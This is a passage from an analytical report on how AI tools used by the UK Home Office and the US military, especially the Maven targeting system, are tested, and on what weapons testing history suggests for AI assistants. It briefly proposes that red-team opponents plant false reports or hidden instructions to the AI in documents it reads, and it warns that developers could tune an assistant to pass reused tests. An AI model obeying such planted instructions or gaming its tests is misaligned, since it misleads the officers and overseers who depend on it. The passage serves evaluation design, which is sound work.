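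The larger evaluation has yet to appear. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED in October 2026 that the department monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. The department plans no independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration", although every asylum caseworker in the country now has them.

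## AI targeting and planning tools in use, and the public record of their testing

Unlike the Home Office, which published a fault rate for its summaries, the US military does not seem to have published a current error rate for its main AI targeting tool, the Maven Smart System. It used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. The few accuracy figures available for Maven date from 2024 and came out through the press.

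### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data analytics company, became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. In 2024, the US command responsible for the Middle East fed Maven data from 179 sources.

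Maven's image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target. Users can confirm or correct a target's label, select a target, and see a ranked list of the forces that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. They can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Maven is a decision aid because people make these choices, although it also passes on their orders.

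Maven also includes large language models. Users can ask them questions in plain language, have them look for patterns in thousands of detections, and get suggested courses of action.

### How much faster it makes targeting

CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven. Such a gain could come from reducing the time analysts spend collecting data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Maven, said analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and only 3 percent analysing it.

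If that rough estimate is right, faster targeting need not be more careless, because a team could work ten times as fast without spending less time on analysis. A task that used to take 100 minutes included 3 minutes of analysis, so Maven would only have to cut the other 97 minutes to 7.

Larger gains are harder to explain this way. An anonymous official at the Pentagon's imagery agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models had added a fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, the 100-minute task now takes 2 minutes, which is less than the analysis alone used to take. Either the software now does part of the analysis, or people do less of it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but gives no error figures.

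### What the number of targets cannot show

By 9 April 2026, nearly six weeks into the war, US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, according to US Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. After the first day, they averaged about 300 a day. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* attributes the slower pace to aircraft needing maintenance, crews needing rest, and planners using up their original list of targets, since new ones took time to find and check.

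The first day's total therefore reflects how many targets planners had prepared before the war and how many aircraft were ready, as well as Maven's speed. To estimate Maven's contribution, researchers would need to know how many targets the same forces could have struck without it. They would also need to know how many of the targets were the right ones, because a strike on a decoy or an empty building still counts toward the total.

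The closest thing to a comparison comes from Scarlet Dragon, an earlier series of Army exercises. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This suggests a large saving in labour, but the modern team was in an exercise and the older one was in a war, and communications and sensors had improved in the two decades between them. A fairer test would give two similar teams the same exercise, one with Maven and one without.

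With 20 people on duty at all times, a team could spend an average of about 29 minutes of staff time on each of 1,000 targets in a day. That might be enough for a proper check if analysts had already studied most of the targets, but not if they had to investigate each one from scratch. The real headquarters probably had far more staff. The military could show whether the checks were adequate by publishing how long people spent on them and how many targets they rejected.

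The Pentagon has published very little about how Maven performed. It and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance during the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and the Pentagon also declined to give Breaking Defense (2026) specific examples of what the system had produced. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. This growth shows that the military relies on Maven more and more, but it doesn't measure Maven's accuracy.

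### The 2024 accuracy figures

Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, while human analysts identified 84 percent, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times later cited. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, so these numbers are weak evidence about the software that the military used in Iran.

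The 2024 rates show why speed and accuracy need to appear together. Suppose an analyst labels 100 objects an hour and the software labels 1,000. At those rates, the analyst would get 84 right and 16 wrong, while the software would get 600 right and 400 wrong. The software would correctly identify about seven times as many objects but make 25 times as many mistakes.

As with the plans in DASH-2, checking the labels could use up most of the time saved. If each check took 30 seconds, an analyst would need more than eight hours to check all 1,000 labels, and could have labelled about 830 objects without the software in that time. The software would help much more if it showed the analyst which labels were doubtful or which objects mattered.

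The 60 percent figure is also for the software alone, whereas Maven's users can correct its labels. It does not distinguish between overlooking a missile launcher, which might leave a threat in place, and mistaking a civilian lorry for one, which could kill the driver.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. US officials told the *New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The investigation was still under way when the article appeared in May.

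That finding establishes who carried out the strike, but not whether Maven played any part. The error could have come from an old database entry, a wrong label, a person misreading an image, or a weapon that missed. To learn whether Maven was at fault, investigators would need to establish what it displayed, what its users checked, and whether the school was on a list that predated the war.

A full inquiry into one strike could not give an error rate, and an error rate is a poor measure of how severe the mistakes were. If the school were the only mistake among 13,000 targets, the campaign would have been more than 99.99 percent accurate.

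### The general-purpose assistants

Even less is public about the assistants that the Pentagon gives its staff for everyday work, including those on GenAI.mil. The department does not appear to have published an error rate for any of them, or a comparison of staff who use them with staff who don't.

Advana, an earlier Pentagon data platform, shows that heavy use is no substitute for such figures. Andrew Mapes of the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, said that Advana had many users and tools, but that some of the tools may not have served the whole department's purposes. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the platform became a "victim of its own success" and that the department split it into three programmes.

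Assistants are also hard to test because users can change what they do. Breaking Defense reports that military AI toolkits let people with no programming skills build their own software and semi-autonomous agents for routine tasks. Maven has similar features. Even if testers had approved the underlying model, they would not have seen an agent that an officer built afterwards to summarise intelligence reports.

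The department may also replace the model behind Maven's language features, which has so far been Anthropic's Claude. In 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic is challenging the label in court. If Maven switches to another company's model, any existing test results for its language features will be out of date. The National Academies warned that this can happen when developers update AI systems.

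### What the operational test office reported

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, listed 173 systems under its oversight on 30 September 2025. The public list includes several planning and targeting systems, such as the software for air operations centres and an Army ground station called the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node. It does not include Maven, GenAI.mil or the Joint Fires Network, a battle management platform that complements Maven. The office's 28 system evaluations that year did not include one of Maven or a general-purpose assistant.

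The office can examine a system without putting it on the list. In the same year, it published six cybersecurity assessments of the Joint Fires Network and sent Congress two reports on the network's use. It may also oversee classified programmes that it cannot name.

The office's other work on AI, as far as its report describes it, mainly concerned cyberattacks and electronic warfare. It sent Congress a report on testing whether AI systems can survive attack, and it held three working groups on AI. One of its 17 special cyber assessments was of AI. Security matters for a targeting tool because an enemy who could alter Maven's data might hide a launcher or add a fake one, but even a perfectly secure tool can give bad advice.

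The office does check some conventional targeting aids closely. It manages a set of tools, with about 18,000 user accounts, that predict what a weapon will do to its target and what harm it may cause nearby. Staff run explosives tests and collect data from real strikes to check and improve the predictions. This work helps measure how severe the harm would be, but it would not catch every targeting error, such as a school wrongly listed as a barracks.

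Maven looks like a strong candidate for closer oversight by the test office, whose criteria include a programme's cost and the level of congressional interest. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a formal acquisition programme, and the department has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network in its 2027 budget.

### The cuts to the office

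If Maven joins the list, it will come under an office with far fewer staff. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts to 30, keep only one senior executive post, and end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

Reports differ on how large the Pentagon's testing office was before the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives GAO's count of 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* cites a defence official's lower staff figure. The rows of GAO's table add up to a third total.

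| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 126 | Authorised civilian posts before the cut, as reported from GAO's briefing |
| 106 | Filled civilian posts before the cut |
| 94 | People before the cut: 82 civilian and 12 military |
| 89 | Authorised civilian posts in May 2025, from the rows of GAO's table |
| 30 | Authorised civilian posts in June 2025, from the same table |
| 45 | Authorised civilian posts in January 2026, from the same table |

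Some of the differences arise because some sources count posts, others filled posts and others people. The gap between 126 and 89 may be due to posts in units that the reorganisation abolished, but the table does not explain it. It is also unclear why one source has 106 civilians and another has 82. By January 2026, the office had lost between about half and two thirds of its authorised civilian posts, whichever of GAO's starting totals is used.

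GAO's table also shows the oversight list falling from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, a drop of 92. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, a group that monitors government waste and misconduct, reports 99 removals. Both figures could be right if the office added seven programmes in the same period.

The drop in listed programmes exaggerates the loss of oversight, because some programmes had finished testing, some had ended, and others had merged with programmes that stayed on the list. The office removed others because it decided that they no longer needed oversight. But the workload per authorised civilian post has still grown, to about 3.8 listed programmes from either 2.1 or 3.0, depending on which starting total is right.

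### What GAO found in June 2026

The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They said the cuts made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. GAO reported no case in which this had happened.

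Some losses could affect AI in particular. Military Times reports that the reorganisation abolished one unit for emerging technologies and another for networked systems, while new units for cyber and space gained staff faster than most of the office. With this mix of staff, the office may be better at testing whether someone could hack Maven than whether Maven's recommendations are right.

GAO also reported that, as of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying new equipment. The office's staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid operational tests that the law would otherwise require.

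Hegseth cut the office in May 2025, eight months before the AI strategy set its deployment targets, so the cut cannot be a case of those targets crowding out the search for errors. More likely, the cut and the targets came from the same priority. In November 2025, Hegseth told an audience at the National War College that "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle."

### The department's reasons

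Hegseth's order gave savings and duplication as the main reasons for the cut. It estimated savings of more than $300 million a year and cited a review that found functions that were redundant, inessential or not required by law. The claim of duplication has some basis, because the armed services have their own test teams. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

But the services' testers work for the organisations that want the weapons, and Congress created the office in 1983 to address that problem. The department had also not shown Congress how it reached its conclusions. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), members of the armed services committees asked for the analysis behind the cut and the estimated savings. The department had already missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing.

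In the letter, the committee members also complained that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. The usual argument for withholding test results is that an enemy could exploit a published weakness. The members accepted that some findings must stay classified but pointed out that these reports had been public. They also noted that when the office's report is classified or restricted, the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified, unrestricted version. They asked why the reports were removed and when they would be restored.

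### The AI office

The CDAO may lack the staff to fill the gap. Its Responsible AI Division had the job of building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the division had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and that officials told GAO it was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring.

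The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Four said they had not identified the system's operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs after deployment. The department reported 378 uses of AI, so these ten cannot show how common the problems are. The respondents answered in the summer of 2025, and some systems may have changed since.

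Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds two practical obstacles from GAO's survey. The Marine Corps said that tools for responsible AI were not available on its classified networks. The Air Force said that it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. Maven runs on classified networks and uses commercial language models, so its testers could face both problems.

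Even with a full staff, the CDAO would be an awkward substitute for an independent tester. Feinberg's March 2026 memo put it in charge of Maven, and its leaders also have to speed up the use of AI across the department. If its testers find a serious fault, they may have to recommend delaying a project that their own office needs to succeed. The Navy faced the same conflict of interest with the F/A-18 in 1982.

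### Untested, unpublished or found wanting

The 2024 figures show that someone tested the accuracy of Maven's image recognition. To produce them, someone must have compared the labels from both the software and the analysts with a ground truth. No similar figures have emerged for the language models in Maven or for the general-purpose assistants. The department may have tested these privately or not at all.

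There is better evidence that the department tests some AI without publishing the results. The 2024 figures were Pentagon data that became public through a news report, and much of the operational test office's cybersecurity work is classified. But this does not show that anyone tested the version of Maven the military used in Iran, or that any such test covered its users as well as the software.

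The 2024 figures give some support to the claim that Maven did poorly in tests. Its image recognition was much worse than that of human analysts and did very badly in poor visibility. No public evidence supports the claim for the current version. The 2024 figures also don't show that a team with Maven made worse decisions than one without it, because the team using Maven might have caught most of its errors and found targets it would otherwise have missed.

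The table shows what is public about each system.

| System | Speed | Accuracy | Error severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's image recognition, 2024 figures | None | 60% for the software, 84% for analysts | None |
| Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises | About 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 | None | None |
| Maven in the Iran war | 1,000 targets in 24 hours, 13,000 by 9 April | None | None |
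| General-purpose assistants | None | None | None |

Secrecy is easier to justify here than in the civil pilots. If the Pentagon published Maven's accuracy in fog, an enemy would know when to move its launchers. But the Pentagon could publish less revealing figures, such as how often users rejected Maven's recommendations, or what share of struck targets later turned out to be wrong. It could give Congress the rest in a classified report.

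## What weapons testing offers a test of AI assistants

The Pentagon has published much more about its tests of some older weapons than about its tests of Maven. Two of them, the Sergeant York gun and the Patriot missile, used computers to identify targets for crews who had little time to decide whether to fire.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was a radar-directed anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, meant to protect front-line troops from helicopters and attack aircraft. The US Army planned to buy 614 and have the first in service within about six and a half years, which left little time for testing before production. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the contract let the Army order each year's batch at a fixed price on a set date, whether or not testing had shown that the gun worked. Officials did not want to lose those prices, and production was in its fourth year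 before they learned how the gun performed in realistic conditions.

In a developmental test that ended in May 1985, the gun met 141 of 163 contract specifications. Army evaluators considered 7 of the 22 failures particularly significant, including two that involved identifying incoming objects. Connor (1984) had earlier told senators on GAO's behalf that, by the manufacturer's assessment, the gun did not yet meet its specifications for reaction time or for classifying targets by radar.

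The operational test, held from April to June 1985, put the gun into simulated battles. Army planners had decided beforehand that the gun would pass if the force it protected lost 27 to 36 percent less to air attack than a force protected by the Vulcan, the older gun it was meant to replace. A slow reaction or a wrong identification would therefore count against the gun if it led to losses.

Some enemy helicopters stayed beyond the gun's range and attacked the troops from there. Reacting faster would not have helped, and a test against the contract specifications would not have revealed the problem. The Pentagon's new operational test office judged the gun ineffective and only marginally better than the weapons the Army already had. The Secretary of Defense cancelled the gun in August 1985, after the Army had received 64 of them.

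According to Time magazine, Congress had agreed to release more money if the secretary certified that the gun met its contract specifications. The manufacturer's warranty also covered only those specifications. A gun that met all 163 would have met the terms of both and could still have failed to protect the troops. *Safe and Effective* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly warns that technical measures of AI performance may not match performance in operations.

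### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot did its main job well during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did too. But Patriot crews also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

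Patriot's computer wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found several causes. The developers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq might use, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. The Tornado's "identification friend or foe" system, which answers radio signals to show that an aircraft is friendly, had a fault its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had limited information about the airspace because some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States.

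The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have corrected its mistake if they had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, gives the decision time as less than 10 seconds. The two accounts may measure the time from different moments. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, which made sense under heavy missile attack, when a crew that waited could have been killed.

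In Iraq, though, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. There were two shootdowns in about 41,000 flights, or roughly one in 20,000. A test with 1,000 friendly flights at the same risk would have had a 95 percent chance of ending without a shootdown. Testers could have learned more by focusing on dangerous combinations, such as a friendly aircraft that descends towards the battery and doesn't answer its signals.

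The Army already had warning signs. The Defense Science Board reported that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley found that Patriot had also misclassified aircraft in earlier operational tests. The Army assumed that operators would make up for these errors, but never tested that assumption. Better testing would therefore have helped only if someone had acted on the results.

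The table shows what the public record contains about each case.

| Case | Speed | Accuracy | Error severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant York | Reaction time below specification in 1984 | 141 of 163 specifications met; details of identification failures classified | Losses in the protected force measured, but no figure published |
| Patriot, 2003 | About a minute, or under 10 seconds, to decide | At least eight of nine missile engagements successful; two friendly aircraft misidentified | Three deaths |

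### Agreeing beforehand on what counts as a failure

The Sergeant York was supposed to be available for use 90 percent of the time. In the test, it was available at most 64 percent of the time. An Army agency estimated that the figure for the same guns in the same test would have been 33 percent if evaluators had counted time spent waiting for supplies and paperwork as downtime.

For this reason, testers, users and developers should agree on written scoring rules before a test starts. For an AI assistant, the rules would need to cover omissions, refusals to answer and drafts that arrive too late, and specify whether an error counts if the user corrects it. Otherwise, they could too easily settle these questions in the assistant's favour after seeing the results.

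The rules also need to grade failures by severity. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, applies to both hardware and software, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement. It has four severity categories:

- **Catastrophic:** could cause death or permanent total disability.
- **Critical:** could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital.
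- **Marginal:** could cause an injury that costs someone at least one day of work.
- **Negligible:** could cause only a lesser injury.

Each category also has thresholds for financial loss and environmental damage. The standard combines severity with probability to give a level of risk.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
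| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

These probabilities refer to the whole life of an item. In the standard's example scale, "frequent" means a chance of at least 10 percent, and "remote" means less than 1 in 1,000 but at least 1 in a million. Suppose an assistant makes a catastrophic error in 1 of every 10,000 drafts, which would be "remote" if the scale applied to single drafts. If a headquarters uses the assistant for 2,000 drafts a year over five years, the chance of at least one such error is 63 percent, which is "frequent" on the scale.

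The standard also grades software by how much control it has. Software that only informs a person's decision gets lighter checks than software that acts by itself, even if the possible harm is the same. Patriot is a reason to be careful with that distinction, because the crew made the final decision to fire on the Tornado, but their training encouraged them to trust the computer.

### Making the test realistic

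Testers need typical users with typical training. The report on the AWACS radar showed why experts can make a system look too good, but badly prepared users can also distort a test. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley's team found that the crews had completed their training without reaching the required standard. Friendly-fire incidents were still common in that test, and the poor training made it harder to tell how much the new software helped.

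The DoD's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires plans for operational tests to include real users and a contested environment. It also lists workload, situational awareness and trust in the system among the things to evaluate. Questionnaires can help evaluate these, but Hawley warns that people new to a system often "don't know what they don't know."

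Testers also need to vary the conditions deliberately. If they give an assistant complete reports when time is plentiful and contradictory ones when time is short, they cannot tell whether the contradictions or the time pressure caused its mistakes. They should test every combination of time and report quality. Three conditions with two settings each make eight combinations, and testers can use the results from all eight to judge the effect of each condition.

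An active opponent, like the helicopter pilots, finds weaknesses that the planners did not think of. In a test of a military assistant, the opponent could plant false reports or hide instructions to the AI in a document it will read. The opponent should be free to change tactics after seeing how the assistant responds. A civil office may face a similar problem if applicants learn which phrases make the software treat a case as urgent.

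Finally, the developer and the buyer should not judge the results. The Army produced three assessments of the Sergeant York gun's operational test. Its experimentation centre judged the gun ineffective. Its test agency then left out trials in which it thought the aircraft posed no threat, and concluded that the gun had passed. The Army secretary's office called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan and did not mention the limitations that the other two had recognised.

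The Pentagon told GAO that the later assessments used additional and more valid data. That may explain part of the change, but the independent test office reviewed the same data and judged the gun ineffective.

### How many trials a test needs

Suppose an assistant drafts 20 plans without a serious error. If its true failure rate were 14 percent, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through all 20. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is no higher than about 14 percent. For any number of independent trials without a failure, the limit is:

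*Highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of trials)*

For more than about 30 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials if none fail, about 4,700 if one fails, and about 6,300 if two fail.

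A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good assistants. An assistant that fails once in 2,000 trials has half the failure rate the limit allows, but only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If testers ran 6,300 trials and allowed two failures, its chance of passing would rise to about 39 percent. The longer test would be fairer to the developer, and bad assistants would be no more likely to pass.

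### Why many outputs can count as few trials

These calculations assume that each trial is independent but, as with the DASH-2 plans, many outputs from one problem may share the same mistake.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation between outputs from the same problem. At 0, those outputs are no more alike than outputs from different problems. At 1, they are all right or all wrong together. The number of independent trials that the outputs are worth is roughly:

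*Effective trials = total outputs ÷ [1 + (outputs per problem − 1) × correlation]*

In DASH-2, two tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. If solutions to the same problem had a correlation of 0.1, 6,000 of them would be worth about 194 independent trials, and at a correlation of 0.5, about 40.

The Sergeant York's evaluators faced the same problem. They had 51 valid 30-minute trials, which some of them feared were too few. The experimentation centre preferred to count the gun's more than 1,200 opportunities to engage an aircraft. But opportunities within one trial shared the same crew, terrain and tactics. If the correlation within a trial were 0.1, they would be worth no more than about 370 independent opportunities.

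Testers should therefore spend most of their effort on different problems. A few repeats are still useful, because an assistant may answer the same request well one day and badly the next.

### A test plan for an invented assistant

Suppose an army headquarters wants an assistant that reads orders and intelligence reports and drafts courses of action. An officer checks, edits and approves each draft. The testers first agree on four classes of failure. The table includes equivalents for a civil assistant that summarises asylum cases, because a wrong refusal is hard to classify under a military safety standard.

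| Class | Course of action | Case summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1: could kill or permanently disable someone | Sends a convoy through an area its own artillery will be shelling | Leaves out the claimant's account of torture |
| 2: could defeat the purpose of the work | Sends the only bridging unit to two rivers at once | Gets a date wrong and makes a truthful account look inconsistent |
| 3: causes substantial extra work | Gives a unit too little fuel to finish its route | Puts events in the wrong order |
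| 4: causes little or no harm | Misspells a village's name | Repeats a sentence |

The test has three parts, because no single one can measure everything at a reasonable cost.

In the draft test, the assistant works alone on 3,000 different problems that its developer has never seen, and judges grade every fault. If they find a class 1 fault in 9 drafts, the observed rate is 0.3 percent, but at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as high as about 0.52 percent. Writing 3,000 different planning problems would take a lot of work, and variations on a few hundred would provide weaker evidence. A civil office could use old case files instead.

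In the planted-fault test, 100 officers each check six drafts, one of which contains a planted class 1 fault. If 12 officers miss it, the true share of officers who would miss such a fault could be as high as about 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Together, these results give an estimate of how often a class 1 fault would reach an approved plan:

*0.52% × 19% = about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000*

Each limit has a 5 percent chance of being too low, so the combined confidence is at least 90 percent. Showing the same thing directly would require officers to check thousands of drafts. The shortcut assumes that officers miss planted faults about as often as real ones, although planted faults may make them warier.

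In the exercise, 40 planning teams each tackle four different problems, two with the assistant and two without it, which gives 80 plans of each kind. The testers vary the order, the quality of the reports, the time limit and whether the enemy tries to deceive the team. Judges mark the approved plans without knowing which were made with the assistant. The comparison with normal practice matters because officers also make serious mistakes without AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) says users are expected to judge AI against the performance of the system it replaces.

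The headquarters sets the pass conditions before anyone sees a result. These are illustrative:

| Measure | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Time until an officer approves a plan | Exercise | Median at least 25% shorter than without the assistant |
| Viable plans | Exercise | 95% confidence that the share is no more than 15 percentage points lower than without the assistant |
| Class 1 faults in approved plans | Draft and planted-fault tests | Estimated upper limit no higher than 1 in 1,000 |
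| Class 2 faults in approved plans | Exercise | No more than 2 in 80 plans |
| Class 3 and 4 faults | Exercise | No limit, but the time spent correcting them counts towards the total |

The assistant must meet every condition, so speed cannot make up for too many class 1 faults. Some conditions are still loose. With two class 2 faults in 80 plans, the true rate could be as high as about 8 percent. Reducing the margin for viable plans from 15 points to 5 would require about nine times as many plans. The exercise also cannot replace the draft test, because even if 80 plans had no class 1 faults, the true rate could be as high as 3.7 percent.

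For each plan in the exercise, the testers fill in a scoring sheet like this one:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Problem and software version | Problem 37, version 4.2 |
| Conditions | Contradictory reports, 30-minute limit, enemy deception |
| Time to first draft | 40 seconds |
| Time to approved plan | 24 minutes |
| Faults in the draft | One class 1, two class 4 |
| Faults in the approved plan | One class 4 |
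| Judges' grades | Both judges agreed |
| Officer's confidence in the plan | 8 out of 10 |

Here the officer caught the dangerous fault, and the 24 minutes include the time it took to find and fix it.

### When the assistant changes every month

A weapon usually keeps the same design for years, while a company might replace its language model before the headquarters had finished testing it.

Weapons testers have had a milder form of this problem. Successive tests of the Sergeant York used different versions of the weapon, which made the results harder to interpret. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon test weapons in repeated cycles, involve testers from the start and keep collecting feedback from users. It based this advice on how leading companies develop products that combine hardware and software. The Pentagon's software policies already included some of these practices,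 but its policies for most major weapons largely did not. The Pentagon fully agreed with 7 of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with 5 and rejected 1.

The department has since moved further in this direction for software. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction, requires operational testers to link their evaluations to the process that delivers updates. They must accept automated test results and data from real use as evidence if these are realistic enough. This should make testing faster, but although software can record how quickly an assistant responds, it usually takes an expert to notice a missing fact.

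For the invented assistant, testers could rerun the 3,000 problems after each update and have software flag drafts that changed in important ways. Experts would mark those drafts and a random sample of the rest. If they found no class 1 faults in a sample of 300, up to 1 percent of the unflagged drafts could still contain one. This would catch an update that made the assistant much worse, but would not prove that it still met the original standard. After a major update, testers would need to repeat the full test.

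Testers would also have to replace some of the problems each time, because a developer could use earlier results to tune the assistant to pass.

### When tasks are open-ended and experts disagree

The Sergeant York had one main job, but people can ask an AI assistant to do more things than any test can cover. The Pentagon's AI test manual excludes generative AI, so it offers no procedures for testing such a wide range of uses.

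The headquarters could approve the assistant one task at a time. It might allow the assistant to draft supply plans after a successful test but block it from drafting attack plans until a separate test had covered them. Logs of real requests would show which tasks to test next. Users may still ask for help with unapproved tasks, partly because an assistant is easy to talk to. The National Academies warn that adding a chatbot to a system may lead people to expect the give-and-take of a teammate when the system cannot provide it.

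Experts may also disagree about whether a plan is good. Testers can reduce this problem by asking them to look for specific failures instead of rating overall quality. Two officers may prefer different routes but still agree that a convoy shouldn't drive into its own side's artillery fire. For summaries, experts can list the essential facts in each case before they see the AI's summary.

Even a few errors by judges matter when failures are rare. If judges wrongly reported a class 1 fault in 1 of every 100 sound drafts, they would add about 30 false reports to the 9 real ones in the draft test. A second judge should therefore check every reported class 1 fault and a sample of the drafts that the first judge passed. If the judges often disagree even about these faults, the headquarters can't yet set a meaningful pass mark.

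### When slow tests cost lives

Patriot also shows how delay can do harm. It probably saved lives in 2003 by stopping missiles, and an army that had waited for a perfect identification system would not have had that protection.

But cutting tests does not always save time. The Army skipped tests to get the Sergeant York gun into service in six and a half years, then had to add new ones when problems appeared. By the time the program was cancelled, the Army expected the process to take ten years. That was still faster than the average of about 12 years for seven other Army weapons that GAO examined, but the speed was of little use because the gun could not do its job.

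The Army used a similar strategy for the Multiple Launch Rocket System, which entered service in just over six years. But its plan left time for an operational test before full production. The rocket system was also simpler, because it did not have to find and track moving targets, so its success is only modest evidence that the extra test helped.

A graded release would let users benefit from an assistant before testing is finished. Officers could first use it in training exercises. They could then use it for real plans while a second officer checked each one, and drop the second check for a task after enough plans had passed. No class 1 faults in the first 300 plans would suggest a failure rate below about 1 percent, and none in the first 3,000 would suggest one below about 0.1 percent, provided the second officers caught nearly all faults. An assistant for drafting routine letters could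 move through these stages much faster.

Monitoring has to continue after release because users, opponents and the software will all change. The strength of the evidence from monitoring depends mainly on how many outputs experts check, rather than the share of the total. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 outputs, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one instance, whether the assistant had produced 10,000 outputs or a million. The Home Office's 203 checks in four months would have had only about an 18 percent chance of including one.

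### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Assistants are easier to test than weapons in some ways. Firing a missile destroys it, so testers can rarely afford thousands of trials. An assistant can produce thousands of drafts at little cost, although marking them is expensive. Testers can also run the exact version that people will use, whereas a prototype gun may differ from the production model.

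Other differences from weapons make AI assistants harder to test. Guns fail partly because parts wear out, so the average time between failures is a useful measure. An assistant's failure rate depends mainly on what people ask it, so an office that starts giving it harder cases could see many more errors even if the software stays the same.

Weapon failures are also often easier to see. Soldiers notice when a missile doesn't leave its tube, but may never notice that an assistant left out a report. When a gun jams, other guns can usually keep firing, but a fault in a language model can affect every office that uses it on the same day. Buying more copies of the model would provide no backup, and a second officer who used the same assistant to check a plan might repeat its mistake.

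The Sergeant York's final test also came before the Pentagon decided whether to buy hundreds more guns, so there was an obvious point at which to stop. An office that rents an assistant may never face such a decision, because the company can replace the model without a new purchase. The office would have to create its own decision point, for example with a contract that keeps the old version running until the new one passes its tests.
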